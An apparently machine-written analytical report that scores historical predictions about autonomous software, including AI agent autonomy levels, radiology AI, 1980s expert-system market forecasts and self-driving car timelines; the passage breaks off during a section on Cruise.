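# The track record of industry predictions about when autonomous software would arrive

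## How a prediction about autonomous software is checked

For more than forty years, software vendors, chief executives and market analysts have predicted when software would do people's work without supervision. This report examines how often those dates held and how far off the others were. The predictions cover expert systems (programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists), self-driving cars, robotic process automation (scripts that operate other programs' screens as an office worker would), customer-service chatbots and, most recently, AI agents, which use a language model to plan and take a series of actions toward a goal. Scoring these predictions takes some preparation, because "software will do this job by 2020" can mean at least four different things.

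### What counts as autonomous

Autonomous software carries out a whole task without a person directing or checking each step. For example, a program that takes in an invoice, matches it to an order and pays it is autonomous if nobody approves each payment, but a program that suggests the end of a sentence is not.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate the levels with a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At the first level, the user plans the work and finds the data, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises on demand. At the second, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and they divide the work. At the third, the agent runs the project and asks the user for preferences and feedback, and the user may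 be unable to take over. At the fourth, the user only approves, and at the fifth only watches.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must ask before every action has little autonomy, while a simple one that runs calculations in the background all day has plenty. So a high score on a benchmark (a standard test) is evidence of capability but not much evidence of autonomy. Most agents on the market fall short of full autonomy, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions. A forecast of "autonomous agents by next year" could therefore fail even as agents become more capable, because their owners want them to keep asking for approval.

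### Four stages of arrival

A technology arrives in stages, from a working demonstration to a product on sale, then wide use, and perhaps eventually a measurable effect on jobs or output. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) thinks many people wrongly assume that research, hype, deployment and economic change all move at the same speed. His own 2018 forecasts sometimes date each stage separately. For a robot that can find its way around almost any American home, the tables in his *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* give a lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

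One prediction about radiology treated the stages as one. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*), and those ten years have now passed.

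Software that could read X-rays appeared soon after the forecast that AI would replace radiologists. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published in Works in Progress, starts with CheXNet, a 2017 model that could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The US Food and Drug Administration has now cleared more than 700 radiology models, but by one 2024 estimate only 48% of radiologists used AI at all. Radiology jobs have increased, contrary to the forecast. American residency programs offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025, and the number of active radiologists in the country has grown by about 10% in a decade.

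Mousa gives several reasons why the early stages didn't lead to the last one. A model's performance can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply its training data. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has signed. And a study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was there when Hinton spoke, separates the prediction (machines will read the images) from the prescription (stop training the doctors). The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the prescription depended on much that was outside it. Hinton himself said in 2025 that he had meant image analysis only. Read that way, the forecast looks much better, and the technology is still moving toward it. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First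 Read AI* (2026) covers an investigational system from the vendor Aidoc that drafts whole radiology reports, and a supporting study of more than 20,000 scans. The evidence comes from the company that makes the product, but drafting a whole report goes well beyond spotting pneumonia.

Wide use can also come without the effect that everyone expected from it. Mousa tells the story of an earlier generation of software, which marked suspicious spots on mammograms. American regulators approved it in 1998, Medicare began paying for its use in 2001, and by 2010 about 74% of the country's mammograms went through it. Anyone who had forecast rapid adoption would have looked very clever. But when researchers analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the clinics that had taken up the software were doing 20% more biopsies and finding no more cancer. (A doctor still read every film, so this wasn't autonomous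 software. The gap between use and effect doesn't depend on that.)

### Who makes the forecasts, and what they gain

A vendor's forecast is partly an advertisement, because customers who expect everyone to have the product in three years have a reason to buy now. Chief executives also have shares to sell and engineers to recruit. Sometimes customers even pay for a product that has only been forecast. Brooks says many Tesla buyers paid for the software in advance because they expected their cars to soon double as driverless taxis. He says he believed the hype too.

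Analyst firms sell research to companies shopping in a market and often to the vendors in it, and a large forecast for a new product category gives both groups a reason to buy. Investors also publish market figures. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), the two most-cited surveys of the corporate AI market come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. Such sources disagree partly because they measure different things, and the remaining differences favor the companies each publisher has invested in. That doesn't make the figures false, and an independent panel of roughly 1,000 companies produced results consistent with the Andreessen Horowitz survey.

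Independent forecasters have no product that depends on the date, but they can gain a reputation through either scorn or enthusiasm. Some are also more independent than others. Brooks, for example, has founded several robot companies, and he contrasts the remote staff behind Waymo's driverless taxis with his own company's machines, which he says "just work". His stake is a reason to check his scoring, just as a vendor's stake is.

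### What a forecast has to specify

A dated forecast is a public statement that something measurable will be true by a stated time. To check one, a scorer needs a quantity, a place, a date and a measure.

A forecast without a quantity, such as "most offices will be transformed", can hardly fail. The place also matters. Electric cars, another technology that Brooks tracks, made up 89% of new car sales in Norway in 2024 and, by his reckoning, less than 8.5% in the United States in 2025. A forecast that they would reach 30% of sales by 2025 would have been easily met in Norway but missed by a wide margin in the United States.

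A prediction can say that an event will happen by a certain date or no earlier than that date. The second kind is a weaker claim because it fails only if the event happens early, and it stays correct if the event never happens. Brooks predicted in 2018 that electric cars would reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027. In 2026 he called this "a solid prediction" and, in the next sentence, "probably wildly optimistic". Both descriptions are right, because the prediction holds even if sales reach 30% long after 2027. A long run of correct "no earlier than" predictions shows that someone wasn't fooled by hype, but not that they know when things will happen.

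The measure is the part that forecasters most often leave out, and it can decide the result by itself, as the numbers below show.

### Two scores

Two calculations cover most cases:

- ratio = outcome on the due date ÷ forecast value
- slip = year in which the outcome reaches the forecast value − due year

Here is an example with invented numbers. At the start of 2010, an analyst firm predicts that 50% of a country's firms will use a product within four years. At the start of 2014, 10% of them use it, so the ratio of actual to predicted adoption is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. Adoption reaches 50% at the start of 2020, after ten years instead of four, so the slip is six years.

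Judged by the ratio alone, the analysts look badly wrong, but the slip shows that their forecast did come true, only late. Both measures are useful because a different product might also have stood at 10% in 2014, stalled at 15% and then vanished. Its ratio would also be 0.2, but it would have no slip because the forecast never came true. If a forecast is still open, only its minimum slip is known. For example, something due at the end of 2020 that hasn't happened by December 2026 is about six years late so far. A ratio above 1 or a negative slip means that the forecaster expected too little, which is just as much an error. Yes-or-no forecasts, such as a product being on sale by 2018, have a slip but no ratio.

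The result of a check also depends on the measure. Suppose, as another invented example, that someone in 2022 had predicted that half of American business would be using AI by the end of 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from the last weeks of that year, which together give four answers.

| What the survey counts | Late 2025 | Ratio to a forecast of 50% |
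|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% | 0.36 |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% | 0.82 |
| Share of the workforce at firms that use language models | 54% | 1.08 |
| Share of the workforce at firms that use any AI | 78% | 1.56 |

The same forecast can look far too high or far too low depending on whether adoption is measured by firms or by workers. Most American firms are tiny, and large firms adopt more, so the share of firms that have adopted is lower than the share of workers employed at those firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports from a single survey that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

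The US Census Bureau runs that survey every two weeks and also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI six months later, so their answers can be scored as forecasts. At the beginning of 2025 about 9% said yes, and Allen finds that actual use was in line with that by the end of June. In the round from November 2025 to January 2026, the expected figure was 22%. On 3 May 2026, at the very start of the period when that forecast fell due, the national rate was 19.8%, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. That is 0.90 of the forecast, with some weeks left in the period. These are good scores, but they are easy to get because the firms were looking only six months ahead and forecasting their own decisions.

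### Failures are easier to collect

People remember failed predictions and make lists of them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper about forecasts of artificial general intelligence, mentions self-driving cars twice, once for the predictions of 1958 and once for those of 2016. It also cites a failure of the opposite kind, a 1920 *New York Times* editorial that declared spaceflight impossible because a rocket would have nothing to push against in a vacuum. Such examples, however many are collected, can't show how often predictions fail. If an industry makes 100 forecasts and 70 come true, a list of the other 30 can still fill several pages. Vendors' publicity has the reverse problem, because it features the predictions that came true.

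A scorer wants a base rate, meaning how often forecasts of the same kind have come true, and calculating one requires the whole list of forecasts, including the successes. Few people have done this for long-term forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes the handful of attempts. In one set of 18 predictions, 13 (72%) had come true by 2011. A 2002 review by Albright checked technology forecasts published in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field.

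People who know mostly about failed predictions would probably have guessed a success rate lower than 80%. But the 1967 forecasts had 33 years to come true, so their success rate is weak evidence about a vendor's promise of wide use within three years.

After a complete list of predictions, the best evidence is a list fixed before the outcomes were known. Brooks grades his own 2018 predictions, but they are still useful because he hasn't altered their text and he marks the embarrassing ones along with the rest. He also keeps a 2017 snapshot of twenty predictions about self-driving cars by senior executives. Those twenty can't have been chosen because they failed, though whoever chose them may have favored bold statements.

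### Words that change before the due date

From September 2023 until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about use in "any of its business functions". Measured adoption immediately rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the rise to the new question, which picked up uses in marketing, administration and finance. A forecast of 17% by the end of 2025 would have been judged correct because of the change in wording.

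*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that 14% of firms in the second October survey expected to be using AI in production within six months. By April 2026, when that period ended, the regular survey no longer included the question, so there is no directly comparable figure to check the forecast against.

The Census Bureau announced what it was doing, but in ordinary speech the meaning of a term changes without an announcement. When Brooks wrote his predictions, a flying car was a vehicle that could drive on a road and also fly. The term now mostly refers to an electric helicopter with several rotors and no wheels, so a 2018 forecast of flying cars could be counted as correct because of a machine that can't drive. The meaning of "self-driving" has also widened to include taxis that get help from remote staff when they get stuck.

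Brooks has a separate verdict, "hemming and hawing", for results that look like what was forecast but aren't what people were promised. One of his own scores depends on it. In 2018 he predicted that a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would reach a major American city no earlier than 2032. He says Waymo now has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date, but he declines to call his prediction a plain miss because there are humans in the loop. This is a fair reading of what he meant at the time, though it is also a convenient argument for anyone whose prediction has failed. He has since loosened this standard for another of his forecasts, that fifty big cities wouldn't have driverless taxis before 2028, and now counts services with remote helpers against it.

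Forecasters can make a prediction easier to check by defining its terms when they make it. If a term's meaning changes anyway, reviewers can score the prediction under both the original and current meanings. Brooks's taxi forecast still stands under the 2018 meaning but was eight years too pessimistic under today's.

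## Expert systems and the forecast $4 billion market

Vendors began selling expert systems in the early 1980s, and by the middle of the decade analyst firms were forecasting how much companies would spend on them by 1990. It is now possible to compare those forecasts with actual spending and to find out what became of the programs.

### How an expert system works

*Expert Systems in Business* (1987), a report by the London consultancy Butler Cox, describes two main components of an expert system. The knowledge base is a file of facts and rules about one narrow subject, such as faults in telephone exchanges. The inference engine is a general-purpose program that applies those rules to a particular case. Because the two are separate, someone can add a rule without rewriting the program.

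A "knowledge engineer" writes an expert system's rules by interviewing a specialist about how they handle particular cases and putting the reasoning into if-then statements. The engineer then runs the program on new cases and goes back to the specialist with whatever it got wrong. This is slow, partly because specialists often can't explain how they know things.

Here are three invented rules for repairing water pumps:

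1. IF the motor hums AND the shaft doesn't turn, THEN the shaft is jammed.
2. IF the shaft is jammed AND the pump stood idle all winter, THEN the bearing has rusted.
3. IF the bearing has rusted, THEN replace the bearing.

The engine can work backward or forward. Working backward, it starts from a possible conclusion, "replace the bearing", and looks for a rule that would establish it. Rule 3 requires a rusted bearing, rule 2 requires a jammed shaft and an idle winter, and rule 1 requires a humming motor and a shaft that doesn't turn. The program has no rules to establish the facts about the motor, the shaft or the winter, so it prompts the user for them. If the answers fit, it recommends a new bearing, and it can list the rules it used to explain why. Working forward, the engine starts from the facts already entered and applies rules until nothing new follows.

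If a repairer points out that pumps in quarries jam on gravel, the knowledge engineer adds a fourth rule: IF the shaft is jammed AND the pump is in a quarry, THEN clear the inlet. A quarry pump that stood idle all winter now meets the conditions of both rule 2 and rule 4, so someone has to decide which comes first. That takes a minute with four rules, but nearly a third of the applications that suppliers reported to Butler Cox had at least 5,000 rules or the equivalent.

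Most expert systems only gave advice. Butler Cox's examples include helping a doctor with a diagnosis and advising a bank's loan officer. A person still made the decision, so a forecast of spending on these programs was not a forecast that they would work unsupervised.

### XCON

Vendors liked to cite the success of XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure its VAX computers. Customers ordered a VAX as a list of parts, and XCON worked out whether the list was complete and how the parts fitted together. The job suited rules well because DEC made the machines and employed the people who understood them, and a mistake would show up when someone tried to assemble the order.

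XCON was also expensive to maintain. INPUT, an American market research firm, called it "hyped-up" in its 1985 forecast *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990*. DEC had set up a formal training program for knowledge engineers, and a highly skilled in-house group maintained XCON and a related program, XSEL. INPUT thought the cost of upkeep could make some applications uneconomical. Most buyers had no such group, so XCON was a poor guide to the return they could expect.

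Other large companies still expected rapid growth. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, Du Pont had 200 systems in use and expected 2,000 by 1990, while IBM had 50 and expected the number to double every year for the next few years. In 1988 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist with ties to two of the leading vendors, published *The Rise of the Expert Company* with Pamela McCorduck and Penny Nii. The book collects corporate successes, so it does not show how often expert systems succeeded overall.

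### The forecasts of 1983 to 1988

Analysts had very little sales history to go on. Laws (1983), in *IRD Report*, relayed a magazine notice of a study by International Resource Development. The firm put revenue from all AI hardware, software and services at $70 million in 1983 and expected $8 billion within ten years, which would have required growth of about 61% a year. According to the Associated Press (1986), the consultancy Arthur D. Little expected "thinking" computers, then a $250 million business in the United States, to bring in about 500 times as much, $126 billion, by 2005.

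INPUT was more modest. It estimated the market for AI software and services at $65 million in 1984 and forecast $885 million by 1990, or growth of about 50% a year from 1985. Expert system applications would make up $455 million of the total, and the tools and languages for building them another $230 million. (The body of the report gives $445 million for applications, but only the higher figure adds up with the others.)

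Analysts didn't even agree on how much companies were already spending. Butler Cox collected estimates from Dataquest, Gartner, Ovum and others, which put American spending on expert systems in 1986 at anywhere from $400 million to $1 billion. Any forecast made by multiplying such a figure has the same uncertainty. The general view was that European spending on expert system products would grow by five to ten times by 1992.

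By 1988 many vendors were in trouble. Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, of the British research firm Ovum, saw a first wave of investment ending and a second beginning, and forecast growth of over 30% a year well into the 1990s. At that rate, revenue would have nearly quadrupled in five years. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* found that AI vendors' revenue "more than doubled" between 1988 and 1993, which suggests growth nearer 15% a year than the 30% or more Ovum had predicted.

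### Where the $4 billion came from

*Early Expert Systems* (Gill, 1995), a study in MIS Quarterly, mentions a predicted $4 billion market that turned out to be roughly a tenth of that size. The forecast was probably not for expert systems, even though the study is about them.

The most likely origin of the $4 billion figure is a 1985 projection that Gaines (2000) reproduces in *Knowledge Science and Technology*. It forecast an AI market of $4,245 million in 1990, but expert systems made up only $810 million, less than a fifth. The largest category was "AI computers", at $1,570 million, followed by visual recognition at $840 million.

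This projection and INPUT's are quite close on expert systems themselves, at $74 million and $75 million for 1985 and $810 million and $685 million for 1990. The headline totals of $4,245 million and $885 million differ nearly fivefold, mostly because INPUT left out robotics, vision and most specialized hardware.

### What companies spent

The Commerce Department put the world AI market at about $900 million in 1993, including systems that companies and governments built for themselves. Vendors' sales were about a third of that. In North America, expert systems accounted for $350 million, including $150 million in vendors' sales and $171 million in companies' own development.

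The table compares those 1993 figures with the forecasts. Forecasts for 1990 look more accurate than they were because they are compared with figures from three years later. The rows on expert systems use North American figures because the Department gave no world figure, which makes those forecasts look less accurate.

| Forecast | Due | Amount | Ratio to it of all 1993 spending | Ratio to it of 1993 vendor sales |
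|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Resource Development, all AI | 1993 | $8,000m | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 1985 projection, all AI | 1990 | $4,245m | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| INPUT, AI software and services | 1990 | $885m | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| 1985 projection, expert systems | 1990 | $810m | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| INPUT, expert systems and tools | 1990 | $685m | 0.51 | 0.22 |

Vendor sales are the fairer comparison because the analysts were mostly writing for sellers. By that measure, Gill's "order of magnitude" is about right for the AI market as a whole, while sales of expert systems alone were about a fifth of the forecasts. INPUT's total came closest, and if in-house work is counted, the market arguably reached it three years late.

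How late the $4 billion forecast was can't be meaningfully measured, because AI spending eventually passed that figure on products that the forecasters of 1985 didn't have in mind.

### What became of the programs

Sales figures don't measure whether anyone kept using the software. Gill started from a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems, traced an important group of them by telephone, and gathered detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, companies had abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, while about a third were still thriving.

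According to Gill, many systems were short-lived because users hadn't accepted them, their developers had left, the company had struggled to move from building them to maintaining them, or its priorities had changed. Gill concluded that technical or economic failure was not the cause.

*Death of an expert system* (Vedder et al., 2002) describes a group of staff who chose packaging for products such as cosmetics, where a bad match can discolor the contents or make the package fail. Their expert system did this so well that the group stopped meeting to make the decisions and met only to confirm the program's answers. Yet the system fell into disuse, and the group went back to its old process.

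The survival rate of a third may be too high. The catalogue listed commercial applications that were already known, so it presumably missed many projects that were abandoned as prototypes, and the systems Gill couldn't trace may have done worse than the ones he could. But companies replace ordinary software too, and without a survival rate for conventional programs of the same age, nobody can tell how much of the loss was specific to expert systems.

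Other surveys found mixed results. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut the time for a task from days to hours or less, though companies rarely publish their failures. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, which surveyed British organizations, found very little use of expert systems, often in routine roles. Adoption was wide by the loosest measure, a Commerce Department estimate that 70% to 80% of Fortune 500 companies used AI "to varying degrees" in the early 1990s.

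### Why the vendors struggled

Much of the early industry depended on Lisp machines, workstations built specifically to run Lisp, the programming language many AI researchers used. According to INPUT, a tool for building expert systems could cost as much as $80,000 in 1985, plus $30,000 for a single-user workstation. By 1987, Butler Cox found tools that cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and ran on an ordinary microcomputer. Products that needed specialized hardware were selling worse than suppliers and market researchers had expected.

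In 1987 and 1988 the four leading American software start-ups in the field ran into losses and cut staff, and Symbolics, the biggest maker of Lisp machines, had a similar reversal. These troubles account for a good part of the shortfall from the $4 billion forecast. AI computers made up 37% of that forecast. The forecasters had assumed that expert systems depended on these machines, but customers found that they could do without the machines, and the programs could outlast them.

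The founders of these companies met in 2018 to discuss what had gone wrong, and the transcript, Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), shows that they still disagreed. Brad Allen of the vendor Inference blamed early government money. The company had made about a million dollars a month almost as soon as it began shipping, but its customers were early adopters and there was no large market beyond them. Doug Lenat, who had advised Inference, thought the tools were too hard to use, and said customers would switch off the advanced features because they didn't understand them. Feigenbaum quoted the head of Fujitsu's laboratories as telling him, "it's too hard to get the knowledge."

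Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp argued that few start-ups of any kind last ten years, and that expert system companies were no exception. The moderator, Burt Grad, disagreed, saying that many database companies had disappeared too, but the database market became enormous and the expert system market never did. Grad's argument is stronger because the forecasts were about the size of the market, not which companies would survive.

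The other weakness of expert systems was upkeep. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, had already noted that the simplest way to build one suited a small knowledge base that seldom needed changing. Commercial knowledge changes constantly. Paul Harmon, who edited a newsletter on the industry, told the 2018 meeting that if a company handed over a leading knowledge base, it would be out of date within a year or two.

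### The newsletter that expected a recovery

Harmon's early 1990 newsletter, *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990), is a rare case of an industry forecaster checking his earlier predictions. Of eleven predictions for 1989, he counted eight right, one mostly right and two wrong. The eight included a prediction that the overall market would grow slowly. However, the newsletter had also forecast sales figures, and actual sales differed from them.

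| Type of tool | Units forecast for 1989 | Units sold (estimate) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, for PCs and workstations | 7,000 | 4,500 | 0.64 |
| Mainframe | 400 | 237 | 0.59 |
| Lisp-based | 1,100 | 970 | 0.88 |
| Specialized for one kind of problem | 200 | over 200 | over 1 |

The qualitative forecast was easy to mark as correct, but the numbers for the two largest areas of growth were off by more than a third after only a year. Harmon acknowledged this and how rough the estimates were. He also noted that vendors who had once readily supplied figures were now very reluctant to, partly because several had had a worse year than they expected.

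He was optimistic about 1990, declaring that "the AI winter is over", using the industry's term for a collapse in funding and interest. He expected the surviving vendors to prosper for several years, with 1991 and 1992 better than 1990. American tool vendors took in $87.8 million in 1988 and $104.7 million in 1989. The newsletter printed a forecast of $131.1 million for 1990, though its components add up to $141.1 million.

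The revenue forecast wasn't far off. North American vendors of expert systems had sales of $150 million in 1993, so if the two counts are comparable, the forecast came true at most three years late. But the vendors didn't prosper as predicted. Four publicly traded AI vendors lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million between 1988 and 1993, according to the Commerce Department. The department blamed much of the loss among the companies it surveyed on the collapse of the mainframe business, the part of the market that Harmon had called triumphant. The two leading vendors of mainframe expert systems, Aion and AI Corp, later merged, and the press release for the new company didn't mention expert systems.

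Some analysts moved on to the next technology. Tech Monitor called knowledge-based systems one of the computer industry's biggest disappointments of the 1980s. It then reported a forecast for their "most promising successors", neural networks and fuzzy logic (a method for reasoning with degrees of truth). Market Intelligence Research Corp expected the market for technologies that simulate human reasoning to grow from just over $300 million in 1991 to nearly $10 billion by 1998. In 1993 the Commerce Department estimated the combined market for neural networks and fuzzy logic at $150 million.

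### The cautious forecasts

INPUT published a second report in 1985, *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, for companies that might buy the technology. The first report, written for marketing executives and product managers, has a section headed "A.I. Market Exploding". The second warns that expert systems had few practical applications, worked only in narrow areas and needed excessive maintenance. It advises buyers not to adopt AI just to be on the "leading edge", and adds that the systems "may not work, and you may not know it."

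INPUT's report credits Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's plans for a mechanical computer in the 1840s, with noticing that people first overrate a new technology and then undervalue it. INPUT was certain that expert systems would go through this cycle but unsure where in the cycle they were. The forecast can't be scored because it gives no date or quantity, but its reasoning held up well. INPUT expected trouble from inexperienced staff and heavy maintenance, and Gill later found companies that couldn't keep their developers or manage the move to maintenance.

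Chang et al. (1983), three consultants at Butler Cox, wrote that expert systems would not revolutionize data processing in the next five years. The prediction set only an earliest date, so it was fairly safe, but it contradicted a lot of publicity at the time, and it was right.

Four years later Butler Cox reminded its clients that it had been right to expect little in 1983, and told them that expert systems were now ready and that a limited "window of opportunity" had opened. Among 104 of its member organizations, 13% had a system in operation and 62% had one in a pilot, experiment or development. Butler Cox acknowledged the warnings, including a December 1986 headline in New Scientist that the bubble had burst, and mentioned that Brian Oakley, who ran the British government's research program in the field, had cut his predictions for the 1990 market. Oakley turned out to be nearer the truth.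 Butler Cox had taken a large number of pilots as evidence that wide use was close.

d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed British businesses in the same period and found working projects "relatively simple in form and scope". They thought this could be a strength, as it might correct executives' misconceptions.

### What lasted

The rules themselves survived, mostly under other names. Gaines calls this the Michie effect, after the AI researcher Donald Michie, who observed that once people understand how a technique works, they stop regarding it as intelligent and treat it as ordinary computing. The title of Phillips's (1999) thesis on the start-ups of the 1980s, *If It Works, It's Not AI*, makes the same point. By 2000 Neuron Data, which had sold an expert system tool, had become Blaze Software, and its technology handled "business rules" in corporate databases. Business rules are statements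 of company policy that managers can change without rewriting the software around them. Scripted office automation later brought if-then rules back to clerical work.

Harmon's newsletter gives the example of Ask Dan, an expert system for taxes that went on sale in 1990 as Tax Cut for $79.95. Harmon remarked that people buy a tax program because it does the job better than its rivals, not because it is an expert system. Sales like these were hard to count as part of the expert system market, so the forecasts probably look somewhat worse than they were. Gill's survival rate doesn't have this problem because he followed individual systems.

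At least one system came close to doing a job on its own. Gaines describes an expert system that the drug company Eli Lilly built to monitor its fermentation tanks, using the rules of an experienced employee named Phil. Within a few weeks Phil was satisfied that it reliably reached the same conclusions he would have. It took over that part of his work, which had filled 40 hours a month, and paged him or an assistant whenever it found a problem or its conclusion was uncertain. His colleagues called it "Phil in a box", and Phil took early retirement in 1993.

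## Self-driving cars promised by carmakers and Tesla

In the 2010s, carmakers, suppliers and technology companies repeatedly predicted the year when cars would drive themselves. These forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of spending on expert systems, because most of them name an event and a year, so checking them doesn't require estimating the size of a market. The word "self-driving" makes checking harder, because it covered several kinds of machine at the time and people now use it mainly for one that few of the forecasters had in mind.

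### The six levels

SAE International, which writes engineering standards for the car and aircraft industries, grades driving automation from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Either steers or controls its speed | Does the rest, and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road all the time and takes over at any instant |
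| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions, such as a traffic jam | May look away, but must take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself within set limits, such as one city in good weather, and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing, inside those limits |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

Only Levels 4 and 5 are autonomous in the sense that nobody directs or checks each step. At Level 3 the driver has to stay in the seat, ready to take control.

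The levels don't measure how well a car drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can often complete a whole trip without the driver touching the wheel, but it is still Level 2 because the driver has to watch the road throughout. A slow campus shuttle that runs with nobody aboard is Level 4, even though it drives less well than FSD. In China, Tesla now sells FSD under a name that means "Tesla assisted driving" (刘, 2026, *特斯拉股东大会划重点*).

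A car can improve for years without moving up a level of automation. It moves up when its maker trusts it enough to let the driver stop watching the road, and that trust depends on how the car handles rare events, which take a very long time to observe. Gizmodo Australia, looking back at the industry's predictions in 2021, wrote that getting a car to drive itself correctly 80% of the time isn't the hardest thing in the world, and that the remaining 20% was the difference between 2021 and 2030.

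### From family car to taxi

When Brooks made his predictions in 2018, "self-driving" meant a car that went wherever its passengers told it to with no human help, and most people imagined a family owning one. Today it usually means a taxi that customers call with an app, which is much easier to build. A private car that goes anywhere its owner might want has to be close to Level 5, while a taxi company can choose its streets, suspend service in bad weather and have staff clean, charge and retrieve the cars. A reader whose comment is reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* thinks the same is true of Tesla, whose taxi fleet may be nearly safe enough in a few well-studied cities while its privately owned cars are far from it.

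Brooks thinks a taxi that relies on remote staff falls short of what people were promised with Level 4. The companies don't advertise how often their cars need help, but he says the common belief is every few miles. SAE's definitions are more lenient, and since 2021 they have treated advice from a remote worker as assistance, as long as the car does its own steering and braking. A taxi service can therefore meet the published standard for Level 4 and still not be what people expected in 2018. Remote staff also reduce profits, because the appeal of a driverless taxi was saving the driver's pay.

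### Twenty forecasts from 2017

Brooks has republished the same snapshot of twenty predictions by executives for years. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, some as early as 2018. In January 2026 he reported that none of the eighteen had come true, either by its date or since. He uses orange arrows to mark the predictions that he noticed executives had later retracted.

The score of zero out of eighteen reflects something closer to one industry-wide mistake than eighteen independent failures, because nearly all the executives were predicting the same event and all of them needed the same unsolved problem to be solved. Brooks also scores strictly, using the 2018 meaning of the term. In 2015 Anthony Foxx, then the US transportation secretary, expected driverless cars to be in use all over the world by 2025. By then driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American and Chinese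 cities, so a generous scorer could count his prediction as correct.

Most carmakers' forecasts fail under any reading:

- Nissan said in 2013 that it would have several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020. It sold a driver-assistance system instead, and drivers have to supervise it.
- Dieter Zetsche, the chairman of Daimler, thought in 2014 that fully autonomous cars could be ready by 2025. "Could" makes this nearly impossible to fail, though Daimler had no such car in 2025.
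- Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a Level 4 car, with no steering wheel or pedals, working in ride services in large numbers in 2021. Its next chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted in 2019 that the company had overestimated how soon such cars would arrive. In 2022 Ford gave up on Argo AI, the self-driving company that it and Volkswagen had been funding.
- General Motors (GM) told investors in 2017 that it would launch a driverless taxi service in large cities in 2019, and put the launch off a few months before the date.

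Gizmodo Australia adds examples from outside the car industry. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that most Lyft rides would be in fully autonomous cars within five years. The forecast was specific, but the actual share was close to zero. Wang Jin of the Chinese search company Baidu said in 2015 that the company would be selling driverless cars to consumers by 2020. The news site Business Insider forecast 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, although it counted some that were only partly autonomous. By 2020 it was suggesting that total autonomy might be decades away.

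Honda came much closer. In 2017 it expected to have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020, and it released a Level 3 version of its Legend sedan in March 2021. Gizmodo Australia calls that three months late. But Honda had promised less than its competitors. The Legend drove itself only in slow, congested expressway traffic, and its driver had to be ready to take over. Honda built just 100 of them, for lease in Japan. Its forecast did not include how many people would use the car.

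The consultancy McKinsey also made a good forecast in 2017. It expected Level 4 vehicles for specific uses in specific places within about five years, and warned that validating them might take years because engineers had to expose the systems to so many uncommon situations. In 2021, Waymo (Google's sister company), Cruise and Baidu were running vehicles that fit this description.

### Cruise

GM's forecast of a 2019 launch depended on Cruise, a San Francisco start-up it had bought in 2016. In early 2018 GM showed the car it planned to launch, which had no steering wheel or pedals. In July 2019 Cruise said it needed more testing and declined to give a new date. It began charging for driverless rides in part of San Francisco in 2022, three years late.

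In 2021 GM told investors that Cruise could be earning $50 billion a year by 2030. For a while Cruise was ahead of its competitors. According to Brooks, it was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the downtown of a major American city, for anyone who downloaded its app, and it went on to open in other cities. In its early days the service stopped whenever there was a hint of fog, which is common in San Francisco, and Cruise later acknowledged that remote staff were stepping in a few percent of the time.

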